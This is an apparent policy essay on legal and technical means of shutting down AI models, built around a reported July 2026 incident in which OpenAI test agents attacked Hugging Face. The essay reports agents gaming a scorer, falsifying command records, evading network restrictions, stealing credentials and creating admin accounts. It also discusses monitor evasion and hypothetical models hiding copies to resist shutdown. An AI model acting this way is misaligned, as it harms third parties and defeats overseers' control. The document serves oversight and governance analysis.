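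They held these discussions on a message board they had improvised inside an internal service for fetching software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

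The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded its own response to the breach, so the account of that response below relies almost entirely on the company's own statements.

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

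Perez credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, though this may not fully explain why it ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine, and that traffic on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. OpenAI did not deliberately stop the test until 19 July.

Nobody had told the agents to stop, so they were not resisting shutdown in the strict sense. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, even describes "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. But the agents also got around network restrictions, tampered with records and created accounts for themselves, and a model trying to avoid a shutdown could use all of those abilities.

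### Detecting the problem and tracing it

A model that conceals its behaviour could corrupt the evidence that everyone else relies on. By contrast, when someone misuses an obedient model on its developer's servers, the developer has a record of the account and the requests, and the model does nothing to falsify that record.

The evidence from July was mostly reliable, because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI has since installed a monitoring system that reads this text, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

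This kind of monitor is much less useful if the model does not write down what it intends. Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their chain of thought.

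The July agents tried to falsify their records. In about 7 percent of the records Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. These were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI adds that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. The same technique would be far more serious if a model perfected it and used it against its overseers.

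Tracing the attack took longer than detecting it because each company had only part of the information. Hugging Face could not identify the intruder, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own breach, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. The two companies could then tell they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's machines and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

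Until then, even an official with every legal power would not have known whom to order to stop. The July case was also fairly easy, because all the agents ran for one company, which had kept extensive records, and both companies cooperated. A model running on machines rented under false names might take much longer to find. This problem isn't limited to models that resist, since a criminal could hide a stolen copy in the same way.

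### Deciding to stop

OpenAI could have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

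By 5 July the agents had overloaded the internal service. Staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board then and did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. The people who had seen the board in May and June evidently had not made its importance clear to them.

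OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to stop its own test on 27 June, but did not. Perez describes a much simpler failure of the same kind. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes other passengers walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and the man died ten days later.

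The decision is usually easier when a person is misusing a model, because the developer can close one account with little disruption and reopen it if the closure was a mistake. Stopping a misbehaving model may mean abandoning an expensive experiment or withdrawing a service from millions of people, when a faulty test could also explain the evidence. If the model conceals its behaviour, that explanation looks more likely.

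OpenAI has since sensibly reversed its June approach, which let a test continue when staff were unsure. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

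OpenAI's new rule may already have failed once. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. That looks about two hours too long under the rule, unless the reviewers at first judged the alert harmless.

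### Issuing the order and carrying it out

An order about an obedient model only has to name the model and say what the company must do, but an order about a model that may have spread has to cover more. On 19 July, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. An order that named only the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have left it running, because it was a different model.

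The model might also learn about the order before anyone carries it out. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI's staff start using a new model for everyday work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. A model with those permissions could read a discussion about shutting it down. Officials and executives would need a communication channel the model cannot monitor, and neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act provides for one.

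On 19 July, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine hosting their test environment and created a new administrator account. Some of the stolen credentials belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown once it began. They were still pursuing the test, and one of them solved a challenge in the intended way three minutes before the shutdown started. An agent with a reason to keep running might have used the same access to silence alarms or lock out the responders, and it would have had the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown to do so.

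Responders then had to dismantle what the agents had built. In the early hours of 20 July, they shut down six computing environments, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. A person who misuses a chatbot seldom leaves anything comparable inside the developer's systems.

OpenAI's later Control Room system would make the stop itself much faster. It blocks a job's inference centrally, so staff don't need to find every program using the model. This matters more as the number of agents grows, and OpenAI has used 10,000 of them on a single mathematics problem. OpenAI measures the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", so the figure excludes the time spent detecting, investigating and deciding.

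### Verifying the stop and preventing a restart

Anyone can check whether a company has withdrawn a public chatbot by trying to use it, but it is harder to check whether an internal model has been shut down, even for its owner. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of models behind the attack. Two days later the company stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

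Nobody had hidden that version. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the cybersecurity agency CISA to verify that a company had complied with an order. In this case, its inspectors would have been checking a false statement that the company believed was true. To catch the error, they would have needed a complete list of the model's copies, which OpenAI itself evidently did not have. Copies that a model had made in secret would be even harder to account for.

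Keeping the agents offline also proved difficult. OpenAI brought its rebuilt internal service online early on 6 July, and less than 48 hours later agents were back on the public internet through another route. The main model had also done part of its training while the earlier message board existed. When OpenAI reviewed that training, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

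After a developer bans a criminal and restarts the service, the danger returns only if that person or someone like them gets back in. But if the danger comes from the model's own training, restarting the same weights brings it back immediately, so a government order in that case should require the company to fix the model or its containment first. OpenAI moved copies of the July model to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

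### OpenAI's pauses and new containment

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in the months around the breach, each for a different purpose. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the breach, describes how the company cut off its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. The whole sequence worked in this case, since the company noticed the problem, stopped the model, and changed it before partially restarting it.

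The breach led to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and blocked the route the agent had used in two independent ways.

Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. OpenAI runs the models' programs in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real machine), and blocks internet access again at the boundary of the whole cluster. A monitor checks all inference by frontier models and automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. This removes the slowest human step, at least for that kind of escape.

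OpenAI tests the new barriers by having its strongest models try to break them. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published in October, reports that these models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The results support the warning in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

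OpenAI adopted all of these measures voluntarily and could drop them. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A law could adopt the same condition, though the paper's position doesn't mean that a government would enforce it.

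### How long each step takes

The available times vary from seconds to weeks, and the slowest come before anyone gives an order.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act | Up to 15 days after learning of it |
| Companies trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI | 9 days after the first commands ran, 4 after the disclosure |
| Agents spread from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters | Under 13 hours |
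| OpenAI begins stopping the test on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| OpenAI stops the job on 20 September | About 2.5 hours |
| Officials' telephone deadline for Anthropic in June | 90 minutes |
| OpenAI's staff dismiss a serious alert or pause the job | 30 minutes |
| Control Room halts a job's output | 35 seconds after the decision |

Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline, but the government got both of the company's models offline in less than a day, so issuing an order to a known developer does not have to be slow.

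OpenAI is working to cut the 35 seconds to zero. This is worth doing, but it would have made almost no difference in July, when nobody knew for nine days whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would be better to shorten the time between the first sign of trouble and a decision. The bill's 15-day reporting limit is far longer than the agents needed to complete the intrusion.

### What the laws would have done in July

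The four main powers described earlier probably would not have stopped the attack while it was happening, because no official knew about it. The powers differ in what they would have changed before and after the attack.

If SB 1047 had become law and covered the models, it would have been the most useful beforehand, because its shutdown duty applied before training began. OpenAI took nine days after identifying its agents to stop the last known version. A company that had prepared for a full shutdown would probably have had a better inventory. However, McCandlish's remark about the breach suggests that the main model may have fallen below the bill's computing threshold.

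The bill's 72-hour reporting rule might also have helped. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service had counted as a safety incident, the company would have had to tell California's Attorney General by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the rule covered only events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a compromised software service in a test did not meet that standard.

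The government could have tried to use the Defense Production Act to make data-centre operators stop running the model. But the order would have had to name the model, and by the time anybody knew which one it was, OpenAI was already shutting it down. The Act's power to collect information might have been more useful. President Biden's reporting rules, since revoked, would at least have given officials a list of companies with models capable of such an attack, which could have shortened the search.

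Export controls would have done little, since the main model had no customers and OpenAI's American staff could have continued the test.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to describing what happened. The agents tried to fool a scorer instead of completing the task as OpenAI intended, and they got around safety restrictions without permission. Both facts fit the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario. But before the Secretary of Homeland Security could act on that basis, the government would have to show that the bill's exclusion for testing didn't apply.

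### Does the testing exclusion cover an escape?

The draft posted by the U.S. House of Representatives excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to look for flaws. ExploitGym began as a test in a controlled environment, but the agents' conduct no longer met this definition once they reached Hugging Face's working servers, which were outside that environment.

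OpenAI could rely on the words "other structured testing." If red-teaming is structured testing that meets all three conditions, these words presumably mean structured testing that fails at least one of them, which might include a test whose environment was not properly controlled. The agents were still working on ExploitGym tasks when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the test had gone badly wrong but had not ended.

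The government probably has the better argument. Nobody had structured a test of Hugging Face's defences, and Hugging Face had not agreed to one. The exclusion exists so that companies can provoke bad behaviour safely, and extending it to an attack on another business would protect them even when their safety measures failed. But unless Congress limited the exclusion to effects inside the test environment, a court would have to infer that limit from the clause's purpose.

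Even on the government's reading, the agents' conduct inside OpenAI before 8 July might remain excluded. The warnings in late June and early July would then have created no duty to report. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its role in the attack, so its report would have been due on 4 August, by which time it had announced the breach and shut down the models.

The bill also may not cover models that a company keeps to itself, and the main model in the attack was an internal prototype. Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public from 9 July. The Secretary might therefore have had clearer authority over Sol, which millions of people were using, than over the prototype responsible for most of the attack. The public version of Sol also had safeguards that the test version lacked.

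### What Perez's incidents add

Perez's study of recorded AI incidents helps show how typical the July breach was. No stop occurred in about 80 percent of the incidents he retained, and where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal authority. Perez fixed the coding protocol before language models used it to classify the incidents, which made it harder to choose categories after seeing the results.

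For agents, however, the missing element was mostly technical. A resisting frontier model would be an agent, so this finding is more relevant than the overall figure. Someone who read only the overall figure might conclude that new legal powers would solve most of the problem.

The study can't show how often a resisting model would defeat an order. Collections of incidents record harm that people noticed and reported, so they tend to miss cases that somebody stopped early and will also miss successful concealment. Judging whether a stop was possible means reasoning about something that did not happen, often from brief accounts. Two language models may make the same mistakes in these judgements, even if rival companies built them. In most of the incidents, no system tried to avoid being stopped.

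A shutdown can also fail because staff misjudge the danger, as they did at OpenAI in June, when they had both the authority and the technical means to act. Even if Congress gave an agency full authority and required every developer to install a perfect switch, a dangerous model might keep running because the person on duty thought it was harmless.

### Would cutting off the servers be enough?

The argument for shutting a model down at the servers is that it can't do anything without computing power, whatever its goals. Someone who stops its inference doesn't need to persuade it, understand why it misbehaved or settle whether a user or the model was to blame. If the developer controls every machine that runs a copy, the same command ends both misuse and resistance.

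The July breach supports this argument. The agents reached deep into another company's systems, but the model directing them was still running on computers OpenAI controlled. Activity fell when many of their runs ended on 12 July, even though nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. Programs the agents had left on Hugging Face's machines could have continued for a while, but without inference no model could have sent them new instructions. On this view, legislators should be more concerned with whether companies have a fast, central way to cut off inference than with models' motives.

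Opponents of this view accept all of this but argue that people cannot count on the conditions being met. Someone has to know where every copy is running, and OpenAI overlooked one for days inside its own company. People also have to keep control of the machines. By the evening of 19 July, agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and credentials for several systems used to manage and monitor it. They had not taken over the servers that ran the model, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but they had got much closer than the company had thought possible when it designed the test.

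Those agents were also working toward a better score, not trying to survive. They hid little from human reviewers and sometimes ended their own runs. A model that predicted a shutdown could use similar abilities to copy its weights elsewhere or interfere with the cut-off system, and it would have an incentive to do so before anyone noticed. We can't tell from the July breach how well a server cut-off would work against such a model, because the agents never tried to resist one.

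The argument for cutting off servers is correct as long as its conditions hold, as they did in 2026 for the models that caused the known incidents. The design of the cut-off affects how long they will continue to hold. Control Room refuses inference by default, which protects well against sabotage from inside but not against a copy running on somebody else's computers, because that copy doesn't need permission from OpenAI's servers to run.

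## What can be switched off when the developer has lost control?

When a developer can no longer stop a model, the companies that supply its processors, network connections and electricity could still cut it off. Cutting network connections would disrupt other people more than cutting access to processors, and cutting electricity would disrupt them even more.

Before anyone can switch off a model, they have to find where it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists this search first among its emergency measures. Investigators might trace a model through the internet address it uses. If it has reached only a few data centres, shutting those down is relatively straightforward. If it runs on home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), finding every copy may be impossible.

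### Compute providers

A compute provider can close the account used to rent the machines and end the jobs running on them. This works whether the copy of the model was stolen or escaped by itself, as long as it hasn't taken over the provider's management software.

The quickest way to shut down a model running in the cloud is probably to phone the cloud provider. Providers' terms of service usually let them suspend a customer who is causing harm, so a willing provider can act without an order. The law matters when a provider refuses or wants protection from being sued by the customer.

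No federal statute gives officials a general power to make a cloud company stop running a model, and SB 1047's duty on cluster operators never became law. Officials might be able to use the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, subject to the legal doubts described earlier.

If a model breaks into computers, investigators can also ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers it runs on. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the federal criminal rules has let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email-server software, without asking the owners. That operation is probably the closest precedent for removing a model from machines whose owners don't know it is there.

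The precedent has limits. The FBI knew exactly which files to delete, and those files did not move or hide. A warrant also requires evidence of a crime. If a model escaped without any person's help, a provider's lawyers could argue that nobody had committed one.

Stopping the right job is harder if the model is using someone else's account. The agents in the July 2026 breach collected hundreds of passwords and keys. A model with a hospital's cloud credentials could run its copies among the hospital's own programs, and the provider would then have to separate the copies from those programs or cut off both. Barnett and colleagues suggest stronger identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance-work sites, which would make it harder for a model to rent machines under a false name or earn the money to pay for them.

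### Chips that need a renewable licence

A chip with a built-in off-switch could stop a model even if the company operating the chip refused to cooperate. In the usual design, called offline licensing, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. After using up that amount, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another key. A regulator would halt a model by refusing to renew the licences of the chips running it.

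In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a scheme of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wanted AI chips to contain a small secure module to check that the chip was running genuine, up-to-date software and held a valid operating licence. They argued that leading chips already had many of the necessary features, because manufacturers use similar technology to protect phones and cloud servers. They also argued that these features needed hardening against owners determined to defeat them.

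The size of each licence determines how quickly a regulator could stop a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day. If each licence covers that amount, a model running at full speed could continue for up to 24 hours after the regulator stopped renewing. In July 2026, that would have been enough time for the agents to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. A model running at half speed could last two days, because the licence limits the number of operations rather than the time. Hourly licences would allow a faster stop, but an hour-long failure at the licensing office could then stop every chip that depended on it.

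Licences also apply to chips rather than models, so the regulator would have to know which chips were running the model, or stop a whole group of chips along with their other work. Whoever held the key that signs new licences could restart everything, which would make the key a target for thieves and capable models.

Engineers have proposed two ways to build the mechanism. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) would add it to existing chips through their firmware, the software built into a device. The paper estimates that chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year, but says attackers with expensive equipment might break it, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put thousands of independent security blocks into each new chip. An attacker would presumably have to disable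 a great many of them, but the design would not cover chips already in use.

Neither scheme has become law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says manufacturers would probably include licensing only if a regulation or treaty required it. Barnett and colleagues graded hardware-based controls "low" for readiness, the grade they give to measures that lack working prototypes or still have important details to settle.

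Congress is closer to requiring that exporters be able to locate their chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed it and other chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

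The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said staff at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

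The Chip Security Act would help officials find chips but not turn them off. The version that a House committee passed in March covers only chips in or going to foreign countries and gives the department a year to impose a requirement (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Periodic inspections could satisfy that requirement without any tracking device in the chip. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips beforehand.

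### What has to be in place beforehand

Barnett and colleagues graded possible measures by how ready they were in 2025. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or installing controls that cover a whole data centre. They gave low grades to tracking chips through the chips' own hardware, restricting consumer computers, and monitoring by software, which they thought easier to subvert. Nvidia's announcement suggests that remote tracking is now further along than its grade implies.

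OpenAI's Control Room uses software to halt models and seems to work, but it has OpenAI's cooperation. A regulator would need software that worked even when a machine's owner, or the model itself, was trying to defeat it, so the Control Room's apparent success doesn't contradict the low grade for software.

A government could begin with a register of large data centres, inspectors to check it, and a person at each site who can disconnect the machines. Barnett and colleagues recommend starting to track chips soon, because the number of unrecorded chips grows with each year of delay. A register would not show which model a machine was running, but officials would know whom to contact in an emergency.

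### Networks

Disconnecting a data centre from the internet isolates the model without stopping it. In July 2026 this would have ended the attack on Hugging Face but left the agents working inside OpenAI. Disconnection also takes every other customer in the building offline.

The owner of a network can disconnect it voluntarily. If the owner refuses, the main federal power to force a disconnection is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "public peril" or another national emergency. The president can close facilities for "wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States.

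Most internet traffic travels by cable, so the narrower rule would usually apply. An escaped model that was disabling power stations would easily count as a public peril, so the president could close mobile-phone masts and other transmitters. But to close the cables, the president would have to claim that the country was at war or about to be. Congress could fix this by adding the broader trigger to the wire clause, though that would give the president a peacetime power over nearly all American communications.

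The definition of wire communication covers the equipment that forwards messages, so it probably includes internet exchanges and the connections into a data centre. It is much less clear whether it includes the processors that run a model. Franklin Roosevelt used the section after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but no president has used it to shut down internet networks, so courts have not had to answer either question.

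The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, allows a president who has declared an emergency to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and to prohibit transactions involving it. An order under the Act could forbid American companies to sell computing, bandwidth or payment services to a foreign company that was running a stolen model. In January 2021 President Trump relied on the Act when he told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities.

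A runaway model also might not trigger this Act, which requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A model that escaped from a Californian laboratory onto servers in Virginia would be a domestic threat, and there might be no foreign interest in any of the property involved. Besides the exemption for informational materials, the Act protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. It is most useful against a foreign company that knows it is hosting the model and wants to keep its access to American banks and suppliers.

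### Electricity

A utility can disconnect a data centre at the substation that feeds it. But data centres keep batteries and diesel generators for power cuts, often with fuel for a day or more, and some generate their own electricity from gas. Somebody would usually have to go to the site and stop the generators too.

Federal emergency powers over electricity are mostly meant to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate and deliver power during a shortage. Section 215A offers a better basis for a shutdown. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can order measures to protect the grid for 15 days at a time. A cyberattack that endangers the grid can justify the declaration. If a model were attacking the grid from a known data centre, the Secretary could argue that disconnecting the data centre would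 protect the grid. The section would not apply if the model were emptying bank accounts or designing a pathogen.

Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires many large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to disconnect when the grid runs short of power. The law is about blackouts, not AI, but it has led companies to install part of the equipment a safety shutdown would need.

Cutting power to a single building does limited damage, mainly to its other customers. Cutting power to a region does far more, because water pumps, hospitals and food storage need electricity, and so do the people trying to find the model. Gruetzemacher recommends that people keep a physical means of rapidly shutting down all large power plants and grids that cannot be bypassed through a computer, because a model that had taken over a grid's control software could otherwise block the command.

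### Three last resorts

Officials could not stop a model that had spread around the world by disconnecting one building at a time. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

The first was to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the 48 contiguous states would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

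The data centres might survive even the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and nobody can predict the effect on real equipment without setting off a real pulse. The pulse would probably do more damage to the electricity grid, which might stop the model but would also cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

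The second measure was to shut down the global internet, which has no central switch. Vermeer examined three ways of doing it.

| Method | What the government would need | How a model might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Have the largest networks withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Control of nearly all those networks, most of them probably foreign | Through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | By using the numerical addresses directly |
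| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Access to more than 1,500 exchanges and some 600 cables | Through satellites, private links and connections within countries |

He considers the second method the most practical, because the other three organisations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But it might hurt people more than the model. Website names exist because people cannot remember long numeric addresses, but a program can store as many as it needs. Many networks also keep their own copies of the address records, so most lookups would continue for about a day.

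A partial shutdown might still help. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, which would slow a model that needed to copy very large files. But any shutdown, partial or full, would only contain the model. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

The third measure was to release specialised AI against the rogue model. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue model and delete them. The hunter might need as much independence as its target to keep up, and people might then lose control of it as well. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue model would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools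 are more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

These findings are discouraging, but they do not cover ordinary local steps, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer deliberately left these out and suggests that they would probably be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. The study is therefore a reason to act before a model has spread, while officials can still identify such targets.

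### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher's framework relies on automatic cut-offs, which he calls circuit breakers. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. If hundreds of trading agents together set off a crash, a breaker could disconnect the agents, and engineers could restart them once they understood the problem. A damaged breaker should leave the systems disconnected.

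A breaker is less suitable against an adversarial system, which may learn where the threshold is and stay below it. For these cases Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring approval at a higher level. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The next include shutting down cloud regions and networks, and the most severe include cutting off electricity supplies. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

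Verification matters because a contained model may still be recoverable. In one example, a model splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that the emergency is ending, it reassembles the model. Officials who restored the network too early would face the same model again, and it would now have information about how they respond.

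The two approaches overlap more than the framework implies. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet is a circuit breaker, and it would also work on an adversarial model if the model could not tamper with it. A developer also may not know at first which kind of failure it faces. Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside the framework and acknowledges an important gap in telling the two kinds of failure apart.

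Gruetzemacher suggests that officials use a severe measure only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do. This guards against overreaction, but if officials count only damage already done, they will often act too late. For example, cutting off a cloud region might cost $10 billion, while a newly escaped model might have a 20 percent chance of spreading beyond reach and causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss from waiting would be $20 billion, so officials should act even though the model has not yet harmed anyone. Gruetzemacher himself describes a short window after an escape in which a model still depends on a few identifiable machines.

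*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that officials have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

### Not knowing who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times to test how officials might decide in such a crisis. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

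In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they suspected. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread, which would be hard to get while also trying to deter China.

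American emergency law makes it more important to know who is responsible for an incident. If officials blamed China, the president could close cable networks by proclaiming a threat of war, and could impose sanctions because the threat was foreign. If officials then learned that an American model had acted alone, both powers would lose much of their legal basis, even though the model would be just as dangerous and its traffic would still be on the same cables.

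Participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps would suit a law that let officials act before identifying the attacker.

In the second half, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They doubted the government could shut down the affected systems, did not know which ones to disconnect first, and wanted backups for critical infrastructure. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet connections needed to coordinate any response.

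Because the organisers wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread, the exercise can't show how likely that is or whether any response would have worked. It is better evidence about preparation, since people with relevant experience looked for a plan and a list of systems to shut down, and said that the United States had neither.

### Copies abroad and open weights

American officials can order American companies to disconnect machines in the United States, but a data centre in another country is subject to that country's law. Officials might reach an American cloud company's foreign sites through its headquarters, and they could threaten other operators with sanctions. Neither is much use against a government that wants to keep the model, or against an operator who doesn't know the model is there. Gruetzemacher concludes that no single country could manage a widely distributed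 incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

Licensed chips are attractive partly because regulators could still control them after export. A regulator in Washington could refuse a licence to a chip in Dubai without asking anyone there. Other governments might refuse to buy the chips for that reason, and the scheme would not cover countries that make their own.

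Open-weight models are hard to shut down even inside the United States. Downloading and running one is usually legal, so investigators would have no grounds for a warrant until somebody used it for a crime. No one has a list of the copies, either. Operators of large clusters could refuse to run an open-weight model at scale, but a person with a modest number of processors could keep a single copy running unnoticed.

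Barnett and colleagues therefore put more weight on preventing the most dangerous models from spreading, through better security for weights and limits on open release. They also mention building models to run only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked copy hard to use, but they rate that idea low on readiness.

Once copies have crossed a border, the remaining option is an agreement with the government on the other side. In every run of the RAND exercise, participants said they would need to work with other countries, including China, and that a private channel to Beijing, set up before the crisis began, would help. Vermeer likewise argues that governments that had planned together could take many local actions at once, such as disconnecting particular data centres, and would have less need for the global measures he found unreliable.

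## What harm could a shutdown power do, and what would limit it?

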